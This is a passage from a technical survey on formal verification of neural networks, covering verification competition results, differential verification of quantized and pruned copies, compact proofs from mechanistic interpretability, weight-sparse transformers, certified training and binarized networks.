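Verification tools have improved greatly on the collision-avoidance networks, a fixed set of problems, much as SAT solvers did on their early benchmarks. The first verification runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In Duong and colleagues' comparison, two verifiers solved all 186 queries within 15 minutes each, and the 2025 competition allowed about two minutes per query. But these networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can do well by dividing the input region, a method that works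 poorly with thousands of inputs.

Benchmarks in neural network verification competitions are also less like industrial practice than the formulas in SAT competitions. Some come from companies, such as a Collins Aerospace set about predicting when aircraft parts will wear out. Others are applications that the proposers simplified until verifiers could handle them. For example, one database system chooses between several small networks as it runs, and the proposers replaced these with a single larger network because verifiers could not easily handle the choice. The α,β-CROWN team, which helped to propose that benchmark, also replaced the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network.

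Participants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed at least seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025. Teams may also tune their tools to each benchmark. Duong and colleagues noted that α,β-CROWN's competition script set ten parameters separately for each benchmark, whereas NeuralSAT's developers stress that their tool runs without tuning. A tool's benchmark results may therefore overstate how well it would do on a new network without an expert to tune it.

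### What verifiers could and could not solve

In the main part of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 queries, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437, and PyRAT came third with 2,092.

The scores don't show how many queries remained unsolved. On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get a proportion of that, so a tool can score 100 while leaving most of the benchmark unsolved. An overall share of queries solved would also be harder to interpret, because proposers often remove queries that a simple method can already prove.

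Duong and colleagues give a clearer count for the 2022 benchmarks they used. Of the 623 queries, 94 (about 15%) were not solved by any verifier in their study or in the competition. Most of these concerned two image classifiers with about 11,000 neurons each, for which half of the 144 queries were unsolved. Newer tools may have solved some of them.

Some of the verifiers' answers in 2025 were wrong. The number of wrong answers depends on how strictly one judges a counterexample, because the same input can violate a property on one machine and narrowly satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore counted them twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting any counterexample within 0.000001 of a violation.

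| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

(The counts include claimed counterexamples that a tool failed to supply.)

The tolerance raises the error counts because it accepts more counterexamples, and each can contradict another tool's claim that the property holds. Some of the results counted as extra errors may be correct proofs of a property that the network satisfies by a tiny margin. SobolBox is a special case because it samples inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation, which is not a proof.

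A false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample, so the true number of errors could be higher. Two of the benchmarks make these errors easier to detect. One contains only queries with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof is wrong, and the other encodes SAT formulas whose answers the organisers know in advance.

A better remedy in SAT solving is to have solvers write out their proofs so that a small independent program can check them. PICID applies this approach to neural networks. In Isac and colleagues' tests, more than 99% of its proofs passed the checks. The checker rejected two proofs, and in a third case PICID wrongly reported that a property held, though it had marked gaps in the proof at the steps that might be at fault. Writing the proofs made Marabou 1.2 to 1.6 times slower on unsatisfiable queries. Kaulen and colleagues would like to require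 such proofs in future competitions, but the leading tools use fast bounding methods that are hard to document in this detail.

### The distance to deployed language models

The competition's largest network is the image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2025, the queries about it ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The next largest networks had about 68 million parameters, but their queries involved only two or five inputs. So the parameter count alone overstates what verifiers can do, because the competition reaches these sizes partly by keeping the input set small.

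Language models are Transformers, which repeatedly multiply computed values by each other, and these products are harder to bound than ReLU. The competition had two small Transformers for classifying images, with two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. A language model with three billion parameters is about 40,000 times larger. The proposers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. They also replaced layer normalization, which rescales values differently for each input, with a version whose scales are fixed after training. Language models normally rescale for each input, so a verifier would have to bound that operation too.

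The property checked for the small Transformers also doesn't carry over directly to text. An image had to keep its classification when each pixel changed by at most 1/255. Text has no equally natural set of small changes, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The sentence-classifier benchmark instead generates variants of a sentence, turns each into a list of 30 numbers, and draws the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The verifier proves that every point in the box receives the same classification. However, a paraphrase that wasn't generated may lie outside the box, and some points inside may not correspond to any sentence.

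Even on this small problem, PICID failed to settle 185 of the 1,080 queries about these classifiers, with 30 minutes per query and 16 processor cores. Faster tools would leave fewer unsolved, but a language model would still be harder to verify. The classifier gives one answer after one pass, whereas a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the next input. To prove that a 500-token answer never contains dangerous instructions, a verifier would have to follow the network through 500 passes and every possible choice of token. It would also need a definition of "dangerous instructions" that it could check.

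## What could replace the designer's knowledge

Engineers who verify a chip usually have a reference model and know why the circuit works. A trained network comes with no reference model or explanation of why it works, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

### Another network as the reference

Companies often shrink a network before deploying it by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning). They usually test whether the smaller copy is about as accurate as the original. Differential verification instead proves that the two networks' outputs differ by less than a chosen amount on every input in a given set. Nobody has to write down what the network should compute, because the original serves as the reference model.

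A general verifier can attempt this if someone joins the two networks into one that outputs their difference. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tried this in *ReluDiff* with two identical networks, where the difference is always 0. One verifier timed out after several hours, and another could not have proved the result however long it ran. Both tools approximate each network separately, so they don't account for the two networks receiving the same input.

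ReluDiff, a tool by Paulsen and colleagues, pairs each neuron with its counterpart and bounds the difference between the two, layer by layer. Suppose the original computes ReLU(2.1x) and the copy computes ReLU(2x), with x between −1 and 1. The first output lies between 0 and 2.1 and the second between 0 and 2, so subtracting the ranges gives a difference between −2 and 2.1. But the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in size, and ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1.

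Now suppose the next layer multiplies by 3.1 in the original and by 3 in the copy. The new difference is

3.1 × (the difference so far) + (3.1 − 3) × (the copy's value).

This is at most 0.31 + 0.2 = 0.51, which the networks reach at x = 1. Subtracting the ranges would give an upper bound of 6.51.

The method resembles equivalence checking by SAT sweeping, which also pairs internal signals and works from the inputs towards the outputs. However, SAT sweeping merges signals that are exactly equal, which leaves no difference between them to track. Neurons in a quantized copy are only nearly equal to the originals, so the differences remain and can grow with each layer. The pairing also requires the copy to have the same layout as the original. Two networks trained separately would have no obvious pairs, like two multipliers that add their partial products in different ways.

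### Speedups and limits

Paulsen and colleagues reduced the weights of 49 networks from 32 bits to 16 and posed 842 queries about the results. ReluDiff proved 745, and the other two tools each proved at most 413. On one property of the collision-avoidance networks, ReluDiff divided the input region into about 66,000 parts and finished in under a minute. ReluVal, a verifier for single networks, needed more than 66 million parts and over six hours.

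ReluDiff did less well on a digit classifier with 4,096 hidden neurons. When every pixel could change by up to 3 of its 255 grey levels, it proved only 22 of 100 queries, though the other tools proved none. *NeuroDiff* (2020) points out that ReluDiff often loosens its bounds by replacing a formula in the inputs with fixed numbers, and it introduces finer approximations to reduce this problem.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) goes further with a tool called VeryDiff. It represents sets of values as zonotopes, shapes that record which sources of uncertainty several neurons share. The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN on pruned copies of three kinds of network. The speedups are measured only on queries that both tools solved.

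| Networks | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Handwritten digits | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Particle jets at CERN | 77 | 18 | 325 |

The figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on those queries refining bounds. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples on the digit networks, 110 compared with VeryDiff's 62. But the gain in proofs does come largely from tracking differences, since VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many of the digit queries with that feature on as with it off.

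For a classifier, users may care less about the exact scores than about whether both networks choose the same class. Tracking differences between the networks does not help to prove this, and it slowed VeryDiff down. Suppose the tool has proved that class A's lead over class B is at most 2 points smaller in the copy than in the original. Wherever A leads by less than 2 in the original, this bound still allows the copy to choose B.

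Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original is confident. If it gives a class a probability of at least δ, where δ is at least one half, that class's score exceeds every other score by at least

ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9 this is about 2.2. The lead can shrink by at most 2, so it stays positive and the copy must choose the same class. The particle-jet results in the table concern this weaker property, and some of the proofs hold only where the original is almost certain.

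Verifying a network by comparing it with a second one is still hard in the worst case. Proving that two ReLU networks have nearly equal outputs is coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues show that proving they always choose the same class is too. The speedups depend on the two networks having similar weights, and may shrink as pruning or retraining moves the weights apart.

### A faithful copy of a wrong network

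Engineers derive a chip's reference model from a specification, so agreement with the model is evidence that the chip meets that specification. In differential verification, the reference is another trained network that nobody has shown to be correct. If the original network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a faithful copy will do the same. Teuber and colleagues explicitly treat the original network, including its confidence, as trustworthy.

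Differential verification can transfer a proof from one network to another. Suppose someone has proved that the original network's score always stays at least 0.2 above a threshold, and that a revised copy's score never differs from it by more than 0.05. The copy's score then stays at least 0.15 above the threshold. Learned conflicts may no longer hold once retraining changes the weights, but after a small revision, a verifier could bound the change in the score instead of starting again.

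*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses the same approach to verify global robustness, which concerns how a single network responds to small changes to its input anywhere in a large region. This needs no second network and establishes a property of the original. But a robust network can still give wrong answers, since a network that always gave the same answer would be perfectly robust.

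### A mechanism recovered after training

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm the network carries out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used what they learned this way to shorten a proof, much as Intel's team used its designers' insights. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer, with no ReLU neurons and a single attention head, which gathers information from different positions in the input.

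The head gives each number a weight, which is about 3.4 times larger for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. Given 5, 12, 30 and 31, it puts about 77% of the weight on 31 and almost all the rest on 30, so 31 gets the highest score. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but sequences made only of such numbers are rare. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

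Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They devised 102 proof strategies, five of which are in the table.

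| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic: check groups of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic: check only pairs | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with two matrices simplified | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | 2^22 | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Suppose the sequence is 12, 40, 7, 25. To show that the model answers 40, we only need to check the sequences that end in 25, have 40 as their largest number, and contain at most one other number, either 12 or 7. If the model gets all of those right, a mixture of 12 and 7 can't make it answer wrongly. The program also reuses intermediate results and needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

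Sub-cubic proofs need more of the recovered explanation, such as the fact that the head's weights hardly depend on the last number in the sequence. They assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. This reduces the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points.

These results fit the short-proof hypothesis, because a mechanism that nobody designed made a much shorter proof possible. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, models that matched the explanation more closely had tighter bounds. But even the cubic proof allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers, while the average model gives only about 13,000. A guarantee about average accuracy is also weaker than the guarantees Intel's team sought, which covered every input.

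### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle. The attention pattern comes from a product of four matrices, and one component of this product is about 620 times stronger than the next. The explanation covers the strong component. If the proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes that the leftover parts combine in the worst possible way, the error bound becomes orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices out would show that the error is small, but the shorter proof was supposed to avoid that multiplication.

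Addition shows the same effect on a small scale. If 100 errors are each randomly 0.1 or −0.1, their sum is typically about 1 in size. A proof that uses only the size of each error must allow for a sum as large as 10. A proof of a smaller bound must show that the errors do not all have the same sign. If the signs have no pattern, the only way to show this may be to add up all 100 errors.

In a deeper network, such errors have more layers in which to grow. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why the errors do not build up across layers. One remedy they suggest is to replace worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about typical cases. That would give up the main advantage of formal verification, because a heuristic estimate does not rule out a rare input on which the errors do build up.

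### Compact proofs since 2024

The transformers that find the largest number lack the ReLU layers that make up much of a typical network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with such a layer, trained to add two numbers modulo 59, where the sum starts again from 0 at 59, as on a clock. The network places the numbers on a circle, so that adding numbers corresponds to adding angles.

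Earlier researchers knew what went into the ReLU layer and what came out, but not how the layer converted one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 neurons fall into groups, each with its own frequency k. For every possible answer c, the neurons in a group approximate the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle of angles φ. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, as in the usual way of calculating an integral by hand. (The full formula for the scores has another factor that depends on a − b, but it is the same for every c.)

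This explanation shortens the proof as a designer's would. A program only has to bound the gap between the rectangles and the true area, instead of running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The gap depends largely on how evenly the neurons' angles are spread, and the program can bound it in time proportional to the number of parameters. Yip and colleagues counted a bound as informative if the error was smaller than the integral. Such a bound supports the explanation but doesn't prove that every answer is right.

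*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies compact proofs to networks that learn other operations of this kind, such as combining two rearrangements of a list. Two earlier teams' explanations of such networks left out much of the internal structure. The paper's new explanation led to accuracy bounds for a large fraction of the models, and many of the rest turned out not to work as it proposed. Attempting a proof is therefore a good test of whether an explanation is complete, which experiments on a sample of inputs may not reveal.

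*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses larger networks by automating the search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Its algorithms use existing neural network verifiers to prove that a circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a region of inputs, and the experiments cover several vision models. As with a quantized copy, agreement does not show that either the circuit or the network is right. The verifiers must also be able to handle the full network, so their size limits apply to this method too.

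*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies ideas from compact proofs to crosscoders, which describe the activity in several layers of a network with one shared set of features. It identifies the difficulty of writing the proofs as the key bottleneck for larger models, since people wrote them by hand in previous work.

### Training networks with clearer mechanisms

Recovering a mechanism is difficult partly because an ordinary network spreads each computation over many weights. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are 0 (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to 0. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

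Gao and colleagues examined the models, which had learned to predict Python code, on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while preserving its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes double from single ones. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and a person could plausibly trace every one.

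Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and confirmed that the full model then closes nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake. The recovered mechanism explains why any attempt to prove that the model correctly closes nested lists of every length would have failed.

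Sparse models are clearer, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with added layers that translate between the two, hoping to use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one, but the results are preliminary. A proof about the sparse model would apply to the ordinary one only if someone also proved that the two agree, and the two models have no matching neurons to compare.

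The evidence for these circuits comes from experiments, not proofs. Gao and colleagues fixed every node outside a circuit at its average value and found that the model still performed the task, while removing the circuit severely harmed performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports, also from experiments, that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

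To use the string circuit to prove a theorem about the full model, someone would have to bound the effect of every node outside the circuit. The experiment fixes those nodes at their averages, but in the real model they vary with the text, and a proof must assume the worst combination. Weight-sparse models have fewer connections through which this variation can cause errors, so they would be a natural place to try compact proofs next.

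### AI provers and the engineer's reasons

Steve Omohundro, a proponent of provably safe AI, expects theorem-proving AI to transform chip verification. The proof of the double-precision divider took 7.5 hours, which he sees as a sign of extensive search. The tools used for such proofs cannot draw on mathematical libraries like the one for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. But the engineers who designed the chip presumably had arguments for why it was correct. Omohundro thinks an AI with general mathematical ability should be able to formalize those arguments and combine them into a proof about the whole chip.

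An AI could plausibly take over much of the work that Intel's team put into specifications and invariants for chips. But some bugs came from wrong specifications, so the engineers' reasoning was not always complete or correct.

A trained network doesn't come with reasons of this kind. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on some examples, but it doesn't produce an argument that the network behaves well on every input. A prover would first have to discover such an argument, as Yip and colleagues did for modular addition. Omohundro himself doubts that direct analysis of the weights will be practical for transformers, and prefers to require a proof for each action, verified by a small checker.

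The designer's reasons matter less when there is a good reference model. Nvidia's H100 processor contains nearly 13,000 arithmetic circuits designed by AI. No engineer chose their gates one by one, but a circuit that is supposed to add two numbers has an obvious specification, and an equivalence checker can compare it with an ordinary adder. Finding the largest of four numbers and adding modulo 59 also have one-line specifications, but most of the tasks people use neural networks for do not.

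### Finding a short proof and having one

Better provers help when a short proof exists but current tools don't find it, as with xy = yx for array multipliers. A prover that can switch to a different form of reasoning helps in more cases, such as (xy)z = x(yz), where algebraic reasoning succeeds and resolution doesn't.

Verifying ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Unless NP and coNP are equal, which most theorists doubt, any proof system will therefore lack polynomial-length proofs for some true statements about these networks. Even an AI with unlimited mathematical talent couldn't find short proofs of those statements. But this is a worst-case result, and the properties people care about may not be among the hard cases.

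Compact proofs are a promising starting point for AI provers because much of the work needs doing only once. The mathematical argument in each proof by Gross and colleagues holds for any weights, so they could reuse it for all 151 models by rerunning the program. The old argument still applies if retraining produces the same mechanism, but it may give a poor bound if the mechanism changes.

The same models would also be a good test of how much AI provers can add. Their true accuracy is known, and the best handwritten proof that checks only pairs of numbers guarantees an accuracy almost 30 percentage points lower. If an AI prover closed most of that gap without using many more operations, that would show that the human proofs were loose because people had not understood the network well enough. If several strong provers failed, that would be evidence, though not proof, that part of what makes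 even a tiny trained network accurate has no short explanation.

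## Networks trained or built to be verified

A chip designer can revise a circuit when a proof fails, and a developer can likewise retrain a network or choose another kind. Researchers can therefore test fairly directly how much design matters by keeping the data and the verifier the same, changing the network, and measuring proof time. They also have to measure accuracy, because a network that gives every image the same label is trivial to verify but useless.

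### Sparse weights and stable neurons

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* describes a test of this kind on small image classifiers. All the networks went through adversarial training, in which a program looks for a small change to each training image that makes the network misclassify it, and the network then learns from the altered image. The test used the same verifier throughout.

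The researchers first penalized the size of the weights during training, which pushed unimportant ones towards 0, and then set any that were almost 0 to exactly 0. This helps because each linear constraint in the verifier's problem then contains fewer variables.

Without these steps, the verifier could prove only 19 of the first 100 images of handwritten digits robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), even with an hour for each. With sparse weights, it proved 89% of all 10,000 test images robust in at most two minutes each. The average solving time fell from 2,970 seconds to 12, and accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%.

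Next, the researchers trained the networks to have fewer unstable neurons. For each neuron, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its input. The training loss gets an extra term for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + u·l).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable, their product is positive and the term is low. The term is about −1 for a neuron whose input lies between 1 and 3, and about 0.96 for one whose input lies between −1 and 3. Raising the second neuron's lower bound to −0.2 reduces its term to −0.38. The term changes fastest when u·l is around −1 and barely changes when u·l is far lower, so training mostly affects neurons that are already close to stable.

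A digit classifier trained with a strong weight on this term had 16% as many unstable neurons as one trained without it, and the verifier was 65 times faster. Its accuracy was 1 percentage point lower. Weaker settings lowered accuracy by less than half a point and made verification 4 to 13 times faster. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, verification was only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster.

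The 65-fold speed-up is smaller than the backdoor bound might suggest. The bound doubles with each unstable neuron, so if the verifier had to try every combination of phases, making six neurons stable would have made it 64 times faster. The verifier must already have been avoiding most of the combinations in the network trained without the term.

The hardest test allowed each pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph to change by up to 8/255. The extra term raised the share of images that the verifier could prove robust from 7% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 40%. The share of images that withstood a strong attack also fell, from 31% to 27%, so the additional proofs came from easier verification rather than greater robustness.

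Larger networks were still harder to verify. On digits with changes of up to 0.3, the verifier proved the small network robust on 81% of images, but only 60% for a larger one trained with the same kind of term, although the larger one withstood attacks slightly more often. The larger network had to be trained with cruder bounds because the better ones needed too much memory, and this may account for part of the difference.

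### How bounds enter the loss

Certified training makes a verifier's bounds part of the training loss. Ideally, the loss would measure the network's error on the worst allowed version of each training image, but finding that version is as hard as verification. An attack may miss the worst version and so underestimate the error, while interval arithmetic may overestimate it.

With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's lead over the other class. Suppose the lead is 3 on the original image, which gives a loss of 0.05. An attack finds an altered image on which the lead is only 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. Interval arithmetic shows that the lead is never below −1, so the loss is never above 1.31. The worst-case loss is therefore between 0.31 and 1.31.

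Early methods trained on the upper estimate alone, or combined it with the loss on the original image. The resulting networks were easy to verify but inaccurate. More recent methods mix the two estimates:

(1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (loss from interval bounds).

With α = 0.01, the loss in the example is 0.32. The mixture may lie below the true worst case, so a low value does not verify the network. A complete verifier checks the network after training, usually with much tighter bounds.

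Training with interval arithmetic, the loosest method, has generally produced better networks than training with tighter bounds, even though verifiers do better with tighter ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the loose bounds being smoother and more continuous, which makes them easier to optimise. Training on interval bounds also favours weights for which those bounds are closer to the true values. Interval arithmetic ignores links between neurons, as it did with ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so its bounds can be far from the true values, and certified training penalises a network for this gap.

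### The same architecture with and without certified training

De Palma's experiments compare two networks that have the same seven-layer architecture and differ almost only in how they were trained. The teacher was trained adversarially. The student was trained with certified training and was also trained to match the teacher's last hidden layer. The verifier had up to ten minutes for each image. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by up to 2/255.

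| | Teacher (adversarial training) | Student (certified training) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original image | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| Still correct under a strong set of attacks | 73.3% | 70.7% |
| Proved correct for every allowed change | 1.2% | 64.4% |

(The last row covers only the first 500 test images.)

The student is slightly less robust against attacks than its teacher, but the verifier can prove more than fifty times as many of its answers. The attacks and the verifier both fail on about 72% of images for the teacher and about 6% for the student, which leaves those cases unsettled. The architecture, data and verifier are the same, so the difference must come from the trained weights.

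This is good evidence that developers can make a network much easier to verify. It is also evidence against premise 4 for networks not trained with verification in mind, since a modern branch-and-bound verifier failed on nearly all of the teacher's images. Properties of the teacher may still have short proofs that this verifier did not find in ten minutes. The outcome also depends on the data. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 200 classes, with changes of 1/255, the verifier verified 17.4% of the teacher's images and 32.6% of the student's.

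### Certified accuracy in 2026

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) instead train a student network to give altered images the same class probabilities that a teacher gives the originals. A separate part of the loss uses interval bounds. They report the highest certified accuracies so far for ReLU networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network's answer is correct for the original image and under every allowed change. Standard accuracy is the share of original images that the network classifies correctly.

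| Data and largest change per pixel | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Standard accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy | Best certified accuracy in a 2025 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.52% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 35.41% |
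| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% | 27.73% |

The certified accuracy of the adversarially trained networks is probably close to zero. Given 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images for any of these networks.

Conventionally trained image classifiers, often much larger than these, have exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for about a decade, so the certified network at 8/255 is more than 40 points behind them. Roughly half of that gap appears when developers use adversarial training to make a network robust, and the other half when they also require that a verifier can prove the robustness.

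A single pair of standard and certified accuracies can be misleading, because developers can trade one for the other by changing the weight α. As Melis and colleagues lowered α on TinyImageNet, standard accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore compare whole trade-off curves. They search automatically for settings at which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other.

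One comparison found that earlier papers had often tuned their methods poorly, and that recent progress is smaller than those papers suggest, especially for larger changes to the input. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did better where standard accuracy was high, while MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

The figures that Melis and colleagues collected fit this account. When carefully tuned, plain interval training, a method from 2018, reaches a certified accuracy of 35.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That is about half a point below the best ReLU network of 2026. At 2/255, the newer methods beat it by nine points. Tuning and the choice of teacher can also matter more than the choice between recent methods. De Palma's method reached 64.60% at 2/255 in his own experiments, but 59.80% when Melis and colleagues ran it with their teacher and settings.

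### Limiting how fast the scores can change

SortNet, an architecture without ReLU neurons, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in that comparison, 40.39%. Whatever its weights are, no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If every pixel changes by at most 8/255, the correct class's score can fall by at most 8/255 and any other score can rise by at most the same amount. A verifier can therefore prove robustness by running the network once and checking that the correct class leads every other class by more than 16/255, or about 0.063.

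This removes the search but restricts which functions the network can learn. SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, eight points below the best ReLU networks, and 18.18% on TinyImageNet, ten points below. Its standard accuracy on TinyImageNet is only 25.69%.

Certified training and SortNet both serve one kind of property, robustness to small changes. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, point out that developers don't always know before training which properties they will need to verify. They prefer to choose an architecture that makes many kinds of queries easier, and to specify the properties after training.

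### A binarized neuron as a counting rule

In a binarized neural network, every weight and every neuron's output is 1 or −1. Such networks need little memory and energy, so engineers use them on small devices. They also suit SAT solvers. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) gave the first exact translation of a deep network into a Boolean formula.

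The 2020 paper works through a neuron with three inputs x, y and z and weights 1, −1 and 1. A standard rescaling step subtracts 1 from the weighted sum, multiplies the result by 0.1 and adds 0.1. The neuron outputs 1 if the final number is at least 0, which happens when

x − y + z ≥ 0.

Each of the terms x, −y and z is 1 or −1, so their sum is at least 0 exactly when at least two of them are 1. If 1 means "true" and −1 means "false", the neuron's output is true exactly when at least two of the literals x, "not y" and z are true. This is a cardinality constraint, a rule about how many literals in a group are true. The rescaling used decimals, but it only set the threshold at two, so the translation is exact and avoids the rounding errors that cause trouble with floating-point networks.

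Six clauses describe this neuron, but larger neurons need far more. A common translation adds variables that keep a running count, and their number grows in proportion to the number of inputs times the threshold. A neuron with 500 inputs and a threshold of 250 would need roughly 125,000 added variables, and a layer of 300 such neurons would need more than 37 million.

Counting rules also give a solver little to propagate. Suppose the solver sets x to false. If the neuron's output is already set to true, then "not y" and z must both be true. If the output is not yet set, the solver can infer nothing. Most outputs are unset early in the search, so the solver has to choose many values before it reaches a conflict.

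In 2018, Narodytska and colleagues could answer the verification question for up to 95% of the digit images they tried, on a network with five fully connected layers. In 2020 they allowed weights of 0 as well as 1 and −1, setting a weight to 0 if its underlying value was small. A weight of 0 removes a literal from the constraint, which shortens the formula. They reported that their networks were more than 10 to 20 times faster to analyse than those in earlier work, with no loss of accuracy.

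### The solver's share and the network's share

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, improved both the solver and the networks, and measured the two separately.

MiniSatCS is a modified version of the SAT solver MiniSat that handles cardinality constraints directly instead of translating them into clauses. It keeps a count of the true and false literals in each constraint. For the rule "at most 39 of these 50 literals are true", it sets the rest to false once 39 are true. MiniSatCS was more than 100 times faster than the unmodified solver on the same network, so the speed-up came entirely from the solver.

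Jia and Rinard's first change to the networks was to spread the zero weights more evenly across layers. Rounding small weights to 0 had left one digit classifier with 81% zeros overall but only 16% in its first layer. That layer was convolutional, so it applied the same weights at every position in the image, and each nonzero weight appeared in many constraints. Jia and Rinard instead gave each weight a separate on/off switch that training could adjust. The new network had 84% zeros overall and at least 83% in every layer.

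The second change lowered the thresholds by adding a term to the loss that penalises high ones. If a neuron's rule is "true when at most 2 of 100 literals are true", three true literals make the output false, whatever the other 97 are. With a threshold of 50, the solver might have to assign values to more than half of the literals before their values determine the output.

The table shows the effect of each change to the networks, with MiniSatCS as the solver in every case. Solving times are averages over 40 images.

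| Change to the network | Solving time before | Solving time after | Standard accuracy before | Standard accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros in every layer, small network, digits | 756 s | 0.002 s | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Zeros in every layer, small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.267 s | 0.003 s | 54.8% | 55.2% |
| Lower thresholds, larger network, digits | 2,443 s | 0.005 s | 98.9% | 96.3% |
| Lower thresholds, larger network, CIFAR-10 | 206 s | 0.009 s | 53.9% | 35.2% |

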